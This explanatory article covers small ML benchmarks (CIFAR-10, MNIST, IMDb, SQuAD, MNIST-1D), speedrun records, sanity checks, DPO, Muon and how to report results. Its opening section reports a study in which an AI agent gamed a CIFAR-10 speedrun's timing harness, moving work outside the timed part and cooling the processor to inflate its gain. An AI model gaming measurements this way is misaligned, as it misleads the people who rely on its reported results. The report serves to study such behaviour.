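| Claude Fable 5 | 1.83 |

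The last three times come from Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, which used the contest to test whether AI agents can do research. Claude Fable 5 started from Hiverge's program and made a real improvement by training first on pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then enlarging them in two steps. The trick was common in ImageNet contests, but nobody had published it for this one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program.

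Fable's runs cut the training time by 22.0%, as measured by the agents' own test harness. When Fulcrum removed the changes that affected only the measured time and ran the best program 200 times, the reduction was 7.6%. Fable had moved work out of the timed part, looked for faster machines and let the processor cool for 60 seconds before timing began. Verifying a speed record therefore requires checking the timing as well as the accuracy.

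Contestants in CIFAR-10 training-speed contests tune on the official test set, so 94% is a target rather than an estimate of accuracy on new images. Jordan checked for overfitting by running a slower version of the method, built to reach 96%, on three other image datasets without retuning it. It beat published results for ResNet-18 on all three, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 points or less on the others. The comparison favours Jordan's method, which averaged predictions over several views of each test image, while ResNet-18 used only one view. Even so, a method that suited only CIFAR-10 would probably have done worse.

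### Checking that code works

For this use, the best score is one that many people have already reproduced.

- **CIFAR-10:** Jordan's 94% program averages 94.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points between runs. A single run at 93.5% is about four standard deviations low, so something is probably wrong with the installation. A standard ResNet-18 trained from scratch should reach about 95.5%.
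- **IMDb:** a linear classifier that counts single words should get between 88% and 89%. If it gets 97%, the labels have probably leaked into the input.
- **SQuAD:** the scoring script should give 100 when it receives the reference answers. On the version 2.0 development set, a program that always abstains should get 50.1.
- **MNIST:** LeNet-5 should reach about 99.2%.

Another useful test is to shuffle the training labels, which should reduce accuracy to about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50% on IMDb. If accuracy stays well above those levels, the program is getting the answers from somewhere other than the training labels.

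MNIST is the quickest of the four to run but also the least likely to reveal mistakes. A network with a badly chosen learning rate or a faulty layer may still score 97%, so a good MNIST score rules out only gross mistakes.

### Controlled experiments

A small dataset is the right choice when an experiment needs something a large one can't provide, such as a known correct answer or thousands of repetitions.

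Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) needed a known right answer for *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, a way of training a language model on pairs of texts of which a judge prefers one. The usual method first trained a separate model to predict the judge's preferences, then trained the language model to score well on those predictions. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly, by reducing

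$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y with subscript w is the preferred text and y with subscript l is the other text. The model in training gives a text the probability π, and the starting model gives it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred text rises relative to the same ratio for the other text.

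Nobody can write down exactly what human judges want, so Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the judge. They gave their model the first few words of 25,000 IMDb reviews, and it wrote four continuations of each. The classifier then labeled the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs. Because the classifier defined the goal, they could calculate exactly how well any model met it.

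*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* compared methods by how positive their texts became for a given amount of drift from the starting model. DPO produced the most positive texts at every level of drift, even beating a version of the older method, PPO, that could use the sentiment classifier's scores directly. The experiment didn't test how well the methods classified reviews, so IMDb's disputed labels and saturated leaderboard didn't matter.

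*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) used MNIST in a similar way while studying how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. A language model made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only if both started as the same model.

An MNIST experiment tested whether the effect was limited to language. A small network had three extra outputs besides the ten for digits, and its training on the digits ignored those three. A second network started from the same initial values and learned only to copy the first network's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It classified more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or a digit label. The effect disappeared when the two networks started from different values.

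The accuracy of just over 50% would be a terrible result on a leaderboard, but it is clear evidence here because guessing would score only 10%. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when two networks start out identical, a small enough step in training the second towards the first's outputs can't move it away from what the first has learned.

CIFAR-10's advantage is that networks train quickly enough to repeat an experiment on a huge scale. By Jordan's count, Ilyas and colleagues trained 3 million networks for their study of how training pictures affect results. They found that a network's output for a test picture was roughly a sum of separate contributions, one from each training picture included:

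$$\text{output} \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

S is the set of training pictures used, and each w is a number estimated from many runs. Three million runs take more than three years on one A100 at the 34 seconds per network that Jordan gives, and would take under four months at 3.29 seconds.

### Whether small results carry over

People who experiment on CIFAR-10 usually hope their results will also hold for larger models. The best-known recent success is Muon, which Jordan and others developed in 2024. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a network's mistakes into changes to its weights. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page, it cut the CIFAR-10 speed record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

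The usual optimiser, Adam, treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers. As the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) explains, Muon keeps them in the grids, or matrices, in which the network uses them. Any proposed change M to a matrix can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions and makes the strengths equal:

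$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad O = UV^{\top}$$

The strengths are in Σ. If they are 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon replaces them all with approximately 1, so a few strong directions can't dominate what the network learns.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tried this on large language models at the company Moonshot AI. At first its advantage shrank as models and training runs grew. Some weights kept getting larger, which they fixed by shrinking all the weights slightly at every step. The typical size of a change also depended on the shape of the matrix. For one with A rows and B columns it is

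$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\max(A,B)}}$$

so a matrix with 4,096 rows or columns gets changes an eighth as large as one with 64. Multiplying by the inverse of this factor removed the difference. With both corrections, Muon needed only about 52% of the computation that AdamW, a common version of Adam, needed for similar results. Liu and colleagues then used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters. A CIFAR-10 run that lasts three seconds could hardly have revealed weights that grow too large over a long training run.

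The size of Muon's advantage is in dispute. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that optimisers of this kind were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also found that a commonly used AdamW baseline was tuned so poorly that changing only its learning rate could make it up to twice as fast. Even so, companies have adopted Muon, and the Simons Foundation reports that in 2026 DeepSeek released a model trained with it.

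CIFAR-10 provided only part of the evidence for Muon. The Simons Foundation traces Muon to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so its developers also had evidence from language. Rafailov and colleagues likewise tested DPO on summaries and dialogue as well as IMDb, and Meta later used it to train its Llama 3 models.

Other findings carried over only under certain conditions. Training programs commonly flip pictures left to right at random, so a picture often looks the same in two consecutive passes through the data. Jordan made the program alternate between the two versions instead, and this raised accuracy in all 24 CIFAR-10 settings tested, with 400 runs for each option. Alternating improves on random flipping only where flipping itself helps. On ImageNet with light cropping, it increased training speed by more than 25%. With the heavier cropping that is standard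 there, it made no clear difference: accuracy was 66.58% with alternating flips, 66.54% with random ones and 66.78% with none.

Some rankings on MNIST reverse on harder datasets. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, a network modeled on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. FlyVision slightly outscored a ResNet-18 on MNIST when both were trained from scratch, but it scored lower on the two harder sets of photographs.

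| Dataset | FlyVision | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 99.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.03% | 83.44% |
| ImageNet, best FlyVision version | 66.53% | 69.25% |

FlyVision's lead over ResNet-18 on MNIST is 12 images out of 10,000, which could easily be luck unless the two networks share many of their mistakes. FlyVision uses only about 81,000 parameters on MNIST, against 11.2 million for ResNet-18, and it also beat ResNet-18 on chest X-rays. But its MNIST score did not predict how it would compare on photographs.

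A small experiment is most trustworthy when there is a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate at a larger scale and someone has tested at least one intermediate size. Muon's developers and users gave such a reason and tested it at an intermediate size.

### How a simple baseline changes an MNIST score

Researchers who build unusual classifiers often start with MNIST because their methods are too slow for anything bigger. This is reasonable, but almost any method that learns at all will reach an accuracy that sounds high, so the score means little unless it is compared with a simple method's score on the same data.

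Fulton, Tsapara and Fulton (2026), in *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits*, provided such a baseline for quantum circuits simulated on ordinary processors. They reduced each MNIST image to 16 numbers and gave the same numbers to different classifiers, using 15,000 images for training and 3,000 for testing.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Training time per run |
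|---|---|---|
| Small ordinary network | 93.5% | 30 seconds |
| Quantum circuit without entanglement | 87.5% | 6.8 hours |
| Quantum circuit with entanglement | 88.2% | 10.1 hours |

Entanglement links the circuit's quantum bits so that they no longer behave independently. An accuracy of 88% only matches what the linear classifier on LeCun's 1999 list achieved on the standard test set.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Fulton and colleagues learned the 16 numbers together with the ordinary network, so the numbers probably suit that network best. It also has 1,738 adjustable parameters of its own, while each circuit has 162. A linear classifier on the same 16 numbers would be closer in size, with 170. The benefit of entanglement also failed to carry over from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Entanglement raised the score by 0.6 points on MNIST but lowered it by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 when the circuits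 used features that a ResNet-18 had learned on ImageNet.

In *Evolving Hybrid Quantum-Classical Architectures for Image Classification*, Kar, Krutz and Desell (2026) make the more modest claim that a quantum circuit can replace part of an ordinary network and save parameters. One of their hybrids got 96.83% on MNIST with about 101,000 parameters, against 97.48% for an ordinary network with 469,000. But LeNet-5, an ordinary network from 1998, is smaller and more accurate than both, with about 60,000 parameters and 99.2% accuracy.

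Their CIFAR-10 result has the same weakness. The hybrid reached 85.68% accuracy with about 100,000 parameters, slightly higher than an ordinary ten-layer network with 2.6 million. But Jordan's network averages 94% with only 2 million, so the ten-layer network was a weak baseline. The ResNet-18s in both studies were also weak. Kar and colleagues' reached 87.08% and Li and colleagues' 83.44%, whereas a standard ResNet-18 reaches 95.55%. Kar and colleagues trained on 40,000 pictures instead of 50,000, but that is unlikely to explain their gap of more than eight points.

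Kar and colleagues rightly set aside 10,000 validation pictures to guide the search and repeated the search ten times. However, they chose which circuits to present by test performance, and each search tried up to 1,000 candidates. A reader would want to know how many designs they tried for the ordinary networks.

### MNIST-1D

Sam Greydanus and Dmitry Kobak designed MNIST-1D for researchers who want something as cheap as MNIST that still separates methods. Despite its name, it contains no MNIST images. Each example is a line of 40 numbers, compared with MNIST's 784, and a program makes it in these steps, as Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*:

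1. Take one of ten hand-drawn templates, each a line of 12 points that loosely resembles a digit.
2. Add between 36 and 60 zeros and shift the line sideways by a random amount.
3. Add random noise, then smooth the result so that neighbouring points are related.
4. Reduce the line to 40 points.

The task is hard mainly because the random shift can put the same shape anywhere in the image. MNIST digits are all centered, so a method can do well by comparing images pixel by pixel.

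| Method | Accuracy on MNIST-1D |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear method | 32% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 68% |
| GRU, a network that reads the points in order | 91% |
| Convolutional network | 94% |
| One trained person | 96% |

A fully connected network and a convolutional one differ by 26 points here, so a researcher can see the benefit of a better design without thousands of test examples. On MNIST the gap is typically one or two points.

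The small size also makes it practical to run experiments that would otherwise be slow. For example, a program can learn part of the training procedure itself, which requires repeating the training many times. Beebe and colleagues report that Greydanus used this approach to find a good learning rate in about a minute on an ordinary processor, and to learn a new activation function, the formula each unit in a network applies to its input, in about an hour. The new function raised accuracy by more than five points over the standard choices.

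A program generates the MNIST-1D data, so anyone can make a new test set when the old one has been used too often. Because the shapes are artificial, results on MNIST-1D can show that a method handles shifts and noise, but they are not evidence of how it performs on handwriting or photographs.

### Supporting a claim about practical use

A good score on any of the four datasets is at best a reason to test the model on the real task before putting it to work. A company that sorts forms could use MNIST to reject a digit reader that scores 95%, since much better ones are free. To decide whether a reader that scores 99.7% is good enough, the company needs to test it on forms filled in by its own customers and scanned with its own equipment, and to consider the cost of each mistake.

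IMDb and SQuAD can serve as similar first filters for film reviews and encyclopedia questions. CIFAR-10 has hardly any direct use.

### How to report a result

The table lists what a report should state, with an invented example in which researchers test whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They should fill in the first row before they train anything.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
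|---|---|---|
| Question | The comparison, the metric and the smallest gain that matters | Does the new schedule raise accuracy by at least 0.1 points? |
| Split | Which examples trained the final model and which tested it | The official 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures |
| Validation data | Where they came from and what they decided | 5,000 training pictures, 500 per class, used to choose all settings; final models retrained on all 50,000 |
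| Extra data | Pretraining, unlabelled data and altered copies | No outside data; random crops and mirror images for both methods |
| Baseline | How it was tuned, and how it compares with published scores | The old schedule, with 20 settings tried for each method; it averages 95.5%, close to the published 95.55% |
| Seeds | Number of runs, average and spread | Ten new seeds per method, all kept; 95.5% and 95.8%, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 points |
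| Difference | The paired interval and the number of comparisons | 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.5; one comparison on the test set, after three other schedules failed on validation data |
| Second test set | Its source, size and result | The 2,000 new pictures by Recht and colleagues: 89.2% and 89.6%, a gain of 0.4 points with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1 |
| Claim | What the evidence covers, and what nobody has tested | The schedule slightly improves a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10; its effect on larger pictures, other networks and pretrained models is unknown |

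In this example, the second test set also shows a gain, but the set is too small to confirm it, and the researchers should say so in their report. If the new pictures had shown a clear loss instead, the researchers would have had to limit their claim to the official test set.
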